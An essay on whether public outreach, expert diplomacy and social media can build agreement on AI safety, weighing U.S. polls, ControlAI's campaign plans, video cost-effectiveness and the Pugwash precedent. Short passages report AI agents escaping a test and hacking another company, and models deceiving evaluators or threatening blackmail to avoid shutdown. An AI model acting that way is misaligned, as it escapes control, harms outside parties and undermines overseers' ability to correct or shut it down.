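# Can public outreach, education and social media build a global consensus on AI safety? The arguments and the historical record

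## What agreement on AI safety would mean, and what polls show now

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the work deals with people who misuse AI, for example to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Some deals with whether AI systems do what their makers intended, and whether people can correct them or shut them down when they do not. The field also covers more ordinary questions about how companies should test their models before release and what governments should require of them.

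The failures that safety researchers study have begun to occur outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems before either company knew, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In simulations, models have reportedly tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, according to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) from TVW, Washington State's public affairs broadcaster.

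The extinction claim goes much further, holding that advanced AI may kill all or nearly all people. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, gave TVW a short version of the argument. He said companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and nobody knows how to do that safely. If they succeed with current methods, he expects the result to "go catastrophically wrong". The argument depends mostly on the claim about safety, since someone who thinks engineers will learn to control such systems while building them can agree that companies are pursuing superintelligence and still reject the conclusion.

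Many people reject it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the systems through which everyone gets their information. Other sceptics argue that talk of doomsday distracts from harms already under way and could lead to rules that favour the technology giants at the expense of smaller competitors.

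### Who would have to agree, and on what

A consensus is broad agreement within a specific group on a specific claim or policy. The phrase "a global consensus on AI safety" doesn't specify who agrees or on what, so it can mean quite different things.

The group might be the public, whose opinion pollsters can measure. It might be AI researchers, whose agreement would matter because the public and politicians rely on them to judge a technical question. The evidence that researchers agree is thinner than advocates sometimes suggest. Scher told TVW that the median researcher in a survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls AI specialists, gives "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone if development continues. That figure is alarming but is weak evidence of agreement, because the answers behind a median could vary widely. Individual specialists do differ widely. Evan Hubinger,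 a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, The Straits Times reported, while LeCun thinks the scenario is exaggerated.

The group might also be governments, whose agreement takes the form of commitments. A government can accept that a danger exists without accepting any binding rule against it. President Donald Trump has stressed the need to beat China in AI and signed orders to limit regulation by the American states. Developers nonetheless let US intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release, under an arrangement that TVW describes as voluntary. Screening makes little sense unless officials think the models could be dangerous, yet the administration left participation up to the companies.

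What the group agrees on varies just as much. People may agree that a risk exists, that it matters more than other problems, or that a particular policy is the right response, and they can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Stephanie Stewart, a schoolteacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, wanted the government to regulate the companies because of concerns about children and privacy. Both interviews appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A campaigner could correctly count Theusch as worried about AI and Stewart as a supporter of AI regulation, but neither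 put extinction first.

Three groups and three kinds of claim make nine possible agreements. Evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

### Concern, salience and policy support

Pollsters have a different instrument for each kind of claim. To measure concern, they raise a danger and ask how worried people are about it. To measure salience, which is how high people rank an issue among all the issues they care about, they ask people to name the country's main problem or to choose their top issues from a list. To measure policy support, they describe a measure and ask whether people favour it. American polls from 2026 include all of these, and the results diverge so widely that a reader who saw only one sort would badly misjudge the other two. (All the figures here are for the United States; opinion elsewhere can differ.)

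Polls show high concern about AI among American adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September by the Connecticut university, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This included 38% who were "very" concerned and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned, while 25% had little concern or none. In mid-September, Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In October, the Los Angeles Times carried a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, a view held by more Democrats than Republicans.

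The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents harming it on their own. Of those polled, 52% chose people using AI and 33% chose AI agents. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans whose main worry about AI is that it will cause human extinction on its own.

Very few voters consider AI a top issue. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American online magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June. 27% of respondents said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of all respondents believed extinction was likely but did not rank AI as important.

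Voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading political issue. If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so but leave AI out of their top issues, then only about 2% think extinction likely and also rank AI among their top issues. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who think extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of other voters. Because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, rounding alone could explain a gap that small.

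Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see it affect their own lives. That is plausible, though other explanations would fit the same numbers. Some voters may feel, as Theusch does, that nothing they do will make a difference. Others may have agreed with a dramatic sentence in a questionnaire without believing it the way they believe groceries are expensive.

People mention AI even less when they aren't given a list of issues. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. According to the running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership in September 2026, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The closest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1%, the same as in August, and less than 0.5% in most months from March to July.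 Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, so the results can't fully reflect the news that followed, which included an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the risk of extinction and calls from major AI companies for a slowdown. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Ipsos, which polls for Reuters, that they had followed the news of those calls.

Polls from the midterm elections six weeks later give a rough check on whether that news had changed voters' priorities, and AI was not their top issue. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Exit polls from CBS News (2026) put the same two issues in the same order.

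One AI issue did figure in the 2026 elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. But voters could call as many things a major factor as they liked. Roughly nine in ten said it of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living. Such a question is closer to a measure of concern than of salience, because voters don't have to choose between issues.

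The same caution applies to rankings of fears. Each year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of a long list of things and ranks them by the share who are afraid or very afraid. In April 2026, the possibility that AI would harm politics came third, at 51.9%, and harm to the economy from AI came seventh, at 49.7%, according to a Greek news report, Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Because people rate each fear separately, a high rank doesn't necessarily mean high salience. In the same month, only 1% of Gallup's respondents named technology as the country's main problem.

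The table lists the poll answers, starting with the statement that is easiest to agree with and ending with the most demanding. The polls used different samples in different months, so only the large gaps mean much.

| What people said | Source | When (2026) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll | September | 73% |
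| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Blaze, on Politico's poll | September | 63% |
| A significant risk, or near certainty | The Blaze, on Politico's poll | September | 37% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain | May and June | 27% |
| AI is among my top two issues | Jain | May and June | 6% |
| Technology is the country's most important problem (unprompted) | Gallup | September | 1% |

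Support for AI safety policies looks high, more like concern about AI than like the issue's salience. The September survey by Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against. Ipsos found that 55% of adults called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while about a third were unsure or gave no answer. In the same Reuters report in The Straits Times, 73% preferred safe development to staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred staying ahead.

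Those majorities agree on a direction but much less on how far to go. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options on the pace of development, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Politico's poll, as The Blaze describes it, offered a choice between a pause and carrying on, and 48% chose the pause against 31%. Many of that 48% would presumably have accepted slowing down if the poll had offered it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. An advocate of a moratorium can therefore cite either 48% or 30% support, from two reputable surveys in the same month.

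People also agree to a proposal more easily when the question leaves the details open. The Argument's poll found support for a universal basic income if AI causes the disruption people fear, but the magazine's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that respondents might have had $15,000 a year in mind or $50,000. "Slow down" and "independent safety standards" are at least as vague, because they don't specify who would set the standards, what would happen to a company that failed them, or whether Chinese companies would have to meet them too.

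### How the question shapes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March 2026, found more concern than excitement about AI among Americans. Of its 1,397 respondents, 80% were very or somewhat concerned, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% said "concerned".

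The format of the questions can explain the 33-point gap. Sampling error is too small to produce it, and nothing happened in the few days between the polls to calm a third of the country. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, so someone with mild doubts could answer "somewhat concerned" and be counted in the 80%. YouGov asked people to tick every feeling that applied from a list, so the same person could tick "cautious", as 54% did, or "skeptical", as 38% did, without ticking "concerned". Neither figure is wrong, but the higher one counts nearly everyone with some unease, while the lower one counts people who would describe their unease as concern.

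Leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. Bentley University and Gallup also let respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In that poll, 52% chose the middle option and 39% said more harm than good (Gallup, 2026). The two questions are not identical, because Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Timing probably does not explain the difference, since Quinnipiac's result barely changed between March and September.

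Organisations that want a particular policy often explain the issue before they ask about it. In a June 2026 questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026), which favours regulation of advanced AI, told respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let its experts test the most advanced models before release. It said the tests would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and it set out supporters' views before people gave their own. This is a legitimate and useful way to run a message test, a survey or experiment that compares how people respond to different wordings or themes. But the answers come from people who have just read a briefing that most voters have not seen.

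The safest comparisons use the same question at different times. On Gallup's harm question, the share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* adds that nearly half of adults under 30 now give that answer. Opinion soured between 2025 and 2026, but only to roughly where it stood in 2023, the year after ChatGPT brought AI to national attention.

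### Four positions, and the facts that divide them

People in this debate agree that the gap between 73% and 6% exists, but they take four broad positions on what to do about it.

Some want to campaign to the general public about extinction risk, because they think politicians will not restrain a rich and strategically important industry until voters demand it. Others would persuade experts and governments first, since a fairly small number of people can write and enforce rules without waiting for AI to become a major election issue. A third group would start with harms people already feel, such as threatened jobs, risks to children or a nearby data centre, and build support for wider precautions from there. Critics oppose seeking a consensus on AI danger at all, because they think the danger is overblown, or expect the campaign to distract from present harms and give more power to governments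 and the largest companies.

This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. Mass campaigning is worth the money only if campaigns can change minds and make people care more about the issue, and if public opinion can shift without a disaster. Schools and universities can help only if people who learn more about AI come to agree more, which is far from obvious. Both approaches also require public alarm to lead to laws. Going to governments first makes sense only if experts can get rival states to accept the same rules, and if those rules can last without voters' support. Warnings from any of the campaigners could split the public along party lines or spur governments and companies to build AI faster. The critics' suspicions about power also leave everyone else to consider whether a movement started by worried researchers and volunteers will stay under their control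 once companies, political parties and large donors take an interest.

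## The case for campaigning to the whole public

Until recently, people who feared extinction from AI mostly made their case to elite institutions. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on this effort over about a decade, and the people they backed found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Several groups now want to make the case to the general public.

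ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, has published the most detailed plan. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, pays people to make videos about the danger. PauseAI organises protests for an international halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues at the institute have drafted the kind of treaty Yudkowsky and Soares hope for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe applications they have now.

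### Why go to the public at all

Officials who negotiate treaties rarely take bold positions on their own. They absorb the views of colleagues, family and the news, and they watch what legislators and voters want. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), base ControlAI's appeal to donors on this view of government. They think officials will accept a ban on superintelligence only under pressure from many directions at once, because a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and officials can easily ignore a demand from one small faction.

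They also insist that the public hear about extinction specifically. They argue that people who merely dislike AI would settle for half-measures that leave companies free to build superintelligence. ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time on job losses or autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute is more relaxed. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer with approval that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were all fighting for the same thing. The newspaper adds that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's worst fears.

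The campaigners also doubt they could win in private. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a May 2026 evaluation by lgonza and a co-author, counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In Washington, clients paid lobbyists nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to figures Miotti cites, and a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections) raised more than $125 million to oppose candidates who favour regulation. Some of the lobbying money presumably came from clients who want stricter rules. Even so, ControlAI, which had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, could not hope to get as many meetings as the industry, but it could hope to have more voters on its side.

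Another argument is that time is short. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, argues that safety research is unlikely to catch up before someone builds AI with human-level general abilities, and that only public pressure can give researchers the years they need. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

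But such a short deadline also makes it harder to argue for a mass movement. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which lgonza describes as the gold standard for British advocacy, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. It took three and a half years, which is longer than campaigners against superintelligence have if Hinton is right, and it concerned a danger that most politicians already accepted.

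Part of the case is moral, and it would stand even if the campaign failed. If the risk is real, everyone bears it, including people who never agreed to it, so those who believe in it have a duty to explain it plainly to everyone else. Miotti and colleagues say that many researchers at AI companies privately fear extinction but keep quiet about it in public. They also describe a Senate hearing where a senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator assumed that Altman had meant jobs, and Altman talked about employment without correcting him.

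The case for disclosure seems right, but an honest account has to include the disagreement over the danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species.

### From awareness to a ban

ControlAI's plan comes down to four steps:

1. People hear, often enough to remember it, that superintelligence could kill everyone.
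2. They come to rank this among the most important issues facing their country.
3. They press their representatives, who press the government.
4. Governments agree on a ban and make it stick, including in countries that would rather not join.

Miotti and colleagues call awareness the main bottleneck. Most of the lawmakers they meet have never had anyone explain the risk to them, and they find that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing are already listening, unlike most of the public. American polls also make it hard to believe that awareness is the bottleneck, since most adults already say the threat to human survival concerns them, yet very few voters treat AI as a top issue. Campaigners could fairly answer that people can agree with a pollster without understanding the danger. But their plan assumes that better understanding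 would make people rank the issue higher, and they lack evidence for that.

ControlAI gives itself about a 10% chance of success on $50 million a year and about 30% on $500 million, but acknowledges in a footnote that these probabilities come mostly from "gut feeling". In the same footnote, it lists the conditions for success. ControlAI must keep a healthy internal culture while it grows very fast. Its estimates of what advertising buys must hold, and donors must keep paying if the job takes longer than a year. Extinction risk must become a top-ten issue in the United States and two or three other major countries. The governments that champion a ban must not get distracted by the wrong ideas about it. The major powers, including the US and China, must join, or the countries that do join must be strong enough to deter the rest.

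For there to be a 10% chance that all six conditions are met, the chance of meeting each one, once the earlier ones have been met, must average about 68%. That looks generous for the top-ten condition, since Americans rarely name technology of any kind as the country's main problem, and even more generous for the treaty.

The advertising estimate is easier to check. The $16 million that ControlAI would spend on adverts buys between 700 million and 5.3 billion impressions, at $3 to $23 per thousand. Each American adult would see about three adverts near the bottom of that range, or about seven at the average price of $9, spread over several different messages. Miotti and colleagues think a person needs to see each message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, so they consider it more realistic to concentrate on a tenth of adults and reach them about 30 times each, which would miss the other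 nine-tenths even if it worked perfectly.

The campaigners expect less political opposition than most causes face. Campaigns over abortion or marijuana cost hundreds of millions of dollars because each side spends to cancel out the other, whereas almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence. I think this expectation is the weakest part of the plan, because the argument works only on people who already accept that superintelligence would probably kill them. Opponents can simply say that it won't, and super PACs backed by the industry already call the campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

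In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader asked whether more money for ControlAI would provoke more lobbying from AI companies. ControlAI's staff replied that the companies were increasing their lobbying anyway. Another reader thought a ban would be "US-led or bust", because nobody in Washington would follow a British or Canadian example. The staff replied that smaller countries could start the push for a ban and the US could then take over the negotiations.

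Some legislators have at least started work on the rules. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Miotti calls it the first in the world in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban the same month, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and neither proposal would bind China.

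### Buying an audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them.

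Those creators bring their viewers' trust as well as their attention, but they don't always share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously and leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". A fan who trusts his judgement would be less worried about AI than ControlAI might like.

The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, recruits experienced creators from other subjects and introduces them to AI safety. About a dozen took part in its first eight-week programme, including former climate activists and a creator from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to novels. At least 60% of their output had to cover AI's effects on society, which could mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The fellowship's own account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, reports more than 260 pieces of content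 and over 7 million estimated views, or roughly 27,000 views per piece. It also says that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. This suggests that the movement liked their work, but doesn't show whether it persuaded the public.

The Future of Life Institute started a media grant programme in 2025 and had paid for 30 projects by the following spring. According to the application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a feature documentary about the threat from AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

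ControlAI wants viewers to write to their representatives and has a tool for this on its website. Miotti and colleagues report that about 30,000 people have sent more than 200,000 messages, nearly seven each. When ControlAI emails its 180,000 subscribers to ask for this kind of action, about 2% respond.

ControlAI says on its homepage, *Superintelligent AI*, that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you". The messages seem to have played a small part. lgonza and a co-author estimate that British subscribers' 10,000 or so emails won between five and ten of the 125 signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature. Most of the rest came through briefings by about three members of staff, and nearly half the politicians they briefed went on to sign. Both evaluators belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded,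 and they let ControlAI comment on their draft, so I would have distrusted a finding that the emails were very effective. But they credit private meetings, although they note that the emailing only took off in the second half of 2025. The statement the politicians signed calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is milder than a ban.

### What a dollar buys

Funders have had little to go on in deciding which of these efforts to support. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, made an early attempt to compare them. They were not disinterested, since Chen's organisation, Manifund, had funded AI safety videos and was thinking of starting a fellowship for creators, as Chen's introduction makes clear. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

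quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divide by what the videos cost, counting unpaid work at a market salary and subtracting any revenue the channel earns.

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random sample of humanity and higher for viewers who have more influence or have yet to choose a career. Qf, fidelity, is how well a video conveys an important message compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. Qm, alignment, is how close the message is to the one the assessor most wants viewers to hear. It ranges from 1 for that message to −1 for its opposite.

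Abramovitch and Chen estimated, for example, that Miles's channel produced about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. They assumed that viewers watched a third of each video, which gave about 31.6 million viewer-minutes. They found about $300,000 in grants over three years and extended that rate over ten, for a total cost of about $1 million. A YouTube advert costs about 3 cents for a 15-second view, which works out to about 8 minutes per dollar. Miles's channel therefore gets about four times as much viewing per dollar as advertising, even though the advertising figure leaves out the cost of making the advert.

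The quality factors can outweigh the differences in that comparison. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition, and Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a 12. If his alignment is also 1, his 32 minutes become about 380. With the same videos and viewers, but the audience score of 4 that they gave Rational Animations, an animated channel, he would get about 126. Abramovitch and Chen expect audience scores to fall between 0.1 and 100 and fidelity scores between 0.01 and 10, so two assessors using those ranges could give the same channel values that differ by a factor of a million. They could also disagree about whether the channel does good or harm.

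Miles scored highly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Those are good reasons to fund Miles if the aim is to recruit researchers. But anyone who counts one of his viewers as worth twelve ordinary people has already taken a side on whether the whole public is the right audience.

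Creators objected to the data as well as the weights. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short AI clips on TikTok, replied that the post had understated his viewing about tenfold and had put his costs at $24,000 when they were $8,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch defended the higher cost and raised it to $26,000, because Trazzi had worked unpaid for weeks before his grant began. With that cost and Trazzi's viewing figures, the score would be about 120, still nearly seven times the published one. Trazzi also rated the quality of his TikTok clips at 1.0 instead of the post's 0.1, which would multiply the score by ten. He pointed out that the post had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, when the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch agreed that he had used figures for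 the whole channel.

Better figures for one channel came out that December. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, had made a video about a scenario in which AI overtakes people by 2027. In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025), it reported 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watching, at 11 cents an hour including staff time. That is roughly 550 minutes per dollar, with no adjustment for quality, while its second video got about 150. The $16 million that ControlAI would like to spend on adverts would buy about 130 million minutes at YouTube's usual price, whereas the first video got 84 million for about $150,000. But no one can count on a video reaching so many people, and 80,000 Hours had expected this one to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

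None of these figures measure whether viewers changed their beliefs, because someone who watches a whole video and decides it is nonsense adds as many minutes as someone it convinces. Wilson did ask about belief, and 79 of 100 people said that a short text had made them more concerned. However, the study had no comparison group, and 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family.

Chasing views also affects what creators make. Drew Spartz, whose channel did especially well in Abramovitch and Chen's comparison, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. Hardly anyone watched it. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Spartz could reasonably say that the new title brought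 a real experiment to millions of people who would otherwise have missed it. But under the formula, the change would count purely as a gain unless an assessor marked down the video's fidelity, and a creator who kept the milder word would have had few views to show a funder.

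## The case for persuading experts and governments first

A mass campaign needs a demand simple enough for a placard, and its supporters expect that demand to stay the same for years. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that AI policy is badly suited to this. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers passed that level long ago, and a movement built around the letter would now be making a useless demand. Specialists can replace an outdated proposal, but members of a movement often see a new demand as a betrayal, and Leicht expects them to split over it or keep making the old one.

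Campaigners would also struggle to tell whether they were succeeding, because no count of deaths can show whether extinction risk is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying.

Another argument for persuading experts and governments first is that few people make the decisions. A few companies build the most advanced models and a few governments could restrain them, so a few hundred well-placed people could in principle agree on precautions that most voters never hear about. ControlAI's results in Britain fit this view, since private briefings won it far more signatures than emails did.

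A visible campaign also gives opponents something to attack. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to strike out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so because the popular opposition, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked spontaneous. If safety groups had organised it, supporters of the ban could have traced the money and dismissed the people who called in. A movement would also need recruits with other grievances, such as those against big business, and Leicht expects these grievances to take over in the populist politics before the 2028 presidential election. The movement's worst moments would then discredit the researchers whom officials still trust.

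The Senate vote, however, counts against leaving the public out. Leicht considers it one of the few political victories for AI safety in those months, and public opinion brought it about.

### When governments listen to experts

Political scientists have studied how experts bring governments to agree. Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy requires. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their expertise. Even a large group of computer scientists worried about AI would not qualify if they disagreed about how it might kill people or what governments should do about it.

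These communities get their influence from officials' uncertainty. Officials dealing with a familiar problem usually know what their country wants. When the problem is new and technical, they may not, so they ask specialists. The specialists' account of causes and consequences then shapes what officials see as the national interest. If specialists in rival countries give the same account, their governments may find that they want compatible things. Haas adds that officials often ask only after a crisis, and that experts can make their influence last by gaining power inside ministries and international bodies.

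*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) lists the conditions under which other researchers found expert groups persuasive. These groups do better when they can reach all the top decision-makers, when they arrive early enough to set the terms of the debate, and when their rivals are less united. They also do better with respected numerical data and proposals that fit existing institutions. Cross adds the hypothesis that a group's internal cohesion makes it more persuasive, partly because officials see a profession that agrees as more legitimate.

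AI is new and technical, but it meets few of the other conditions. The companies that would have to obey new rules employ many of the leading experts. There is no agreed way to measure the risk of extinction, and a ban on superintelligence would disrupt one of the world's most valuable industries. Haas warns that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds. Even when experts agree, they can achieve only what powerful states allow.

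### The Pugwash conferences

The usual model for expert diplomacy comes from the Cold War. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with far more force than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of the crew. The next year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued a manifesto that warned of the danger to the human race and urged scientists to meet. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village where the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton had an estate.

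Scientists attended the Pugwash conferences by invitation and as individuals, although the communist countries sent what amounted to official delegations (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). They talked in private, and the organisers then published the main findings for politicians and the public. A physicist could therefore try out an idea on the other side without committing a government to it. The organisers took care to look neutral and cut ties with Eaton once Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet. By 1962 the conference had 175 delegates.

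Rethinking Security (2025), a British network of peace and security groups, writes that many people credit the Pugwash conferences with laying the foundations for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. During the test-ban talks, negotiators could not agree on how to detect underground tests without sending foreign inspectors all over the Soviet Union. Historians such as Matthew Evangelista, who wrote the leading study of Pugwash's influence, trace one proposed solution to Pugwash, where American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations in 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept a few. The governments still disagreed about inspections, so the treaty banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. The scientists' idea may have kept the talks going, but it concerned underground tests,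 which remained legal.

The ABM Treaty is a stronger example of scientists' influence. It limited each superpower to two sites for missiles that could shoot down incoming nuclear weapons, too few to defend a whole country. In a 2022 case study that draws mainly on Evangelista's work, Rani traces the scientists' influence step by step.

American scientists had concluded that missile defences would make nuclear war more likely. The cheapest response to such defences was to build more warheads. In a crisis, both sides would also have a reason to strike first, because the attacker's defences would then have only a weakened retaliation to shoot down. The Americans took this argument to their Soviet colleagues, and there is good evidence that they changed the mind of at least one important person, the head of the Soviet delegation. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later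 that year, after further informal meetings. Those meetings happened because Pugwash had introduced the two groups.

After that, the evidence gets thinner. The Soviet scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the country's leader from late 1964, and to other top officials, but few records survive of what the scientists said to them. Brezhnev also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake. He may already have decided that missile defence would never work, in which case he lost little by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and needed the scientists' argument to give it up. So the best-documented success of expert diplomacy may have changed the outcome, or may have helped along something that would have happened anyway. A roughly even chance of helping to slow a nuclear arms race would justify paying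 for a lot of conferences, but it is a weak basis for expecting the method to work again.

Others think the decisive work happened outside Pugwash. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts developed the theory of arms control, that the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. These experts belonged to several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals, which suggests that a community can be influential without being very cohesive. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes the treaty as a deal that served several American purposes, including gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

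Historians disagree about whether Pugwash was an epistemic community. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, uses the term and calls the history of Pugwash a political success story. Kraft and colleagues think it was closer to an international non-governmental organisation, and note that some critics saw its members as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Privacy let the scientists speak freely but left historians with few records, so the dispute may never be settled. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists this privacy among the main obstacles to research.

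### What AI experts have agreed on

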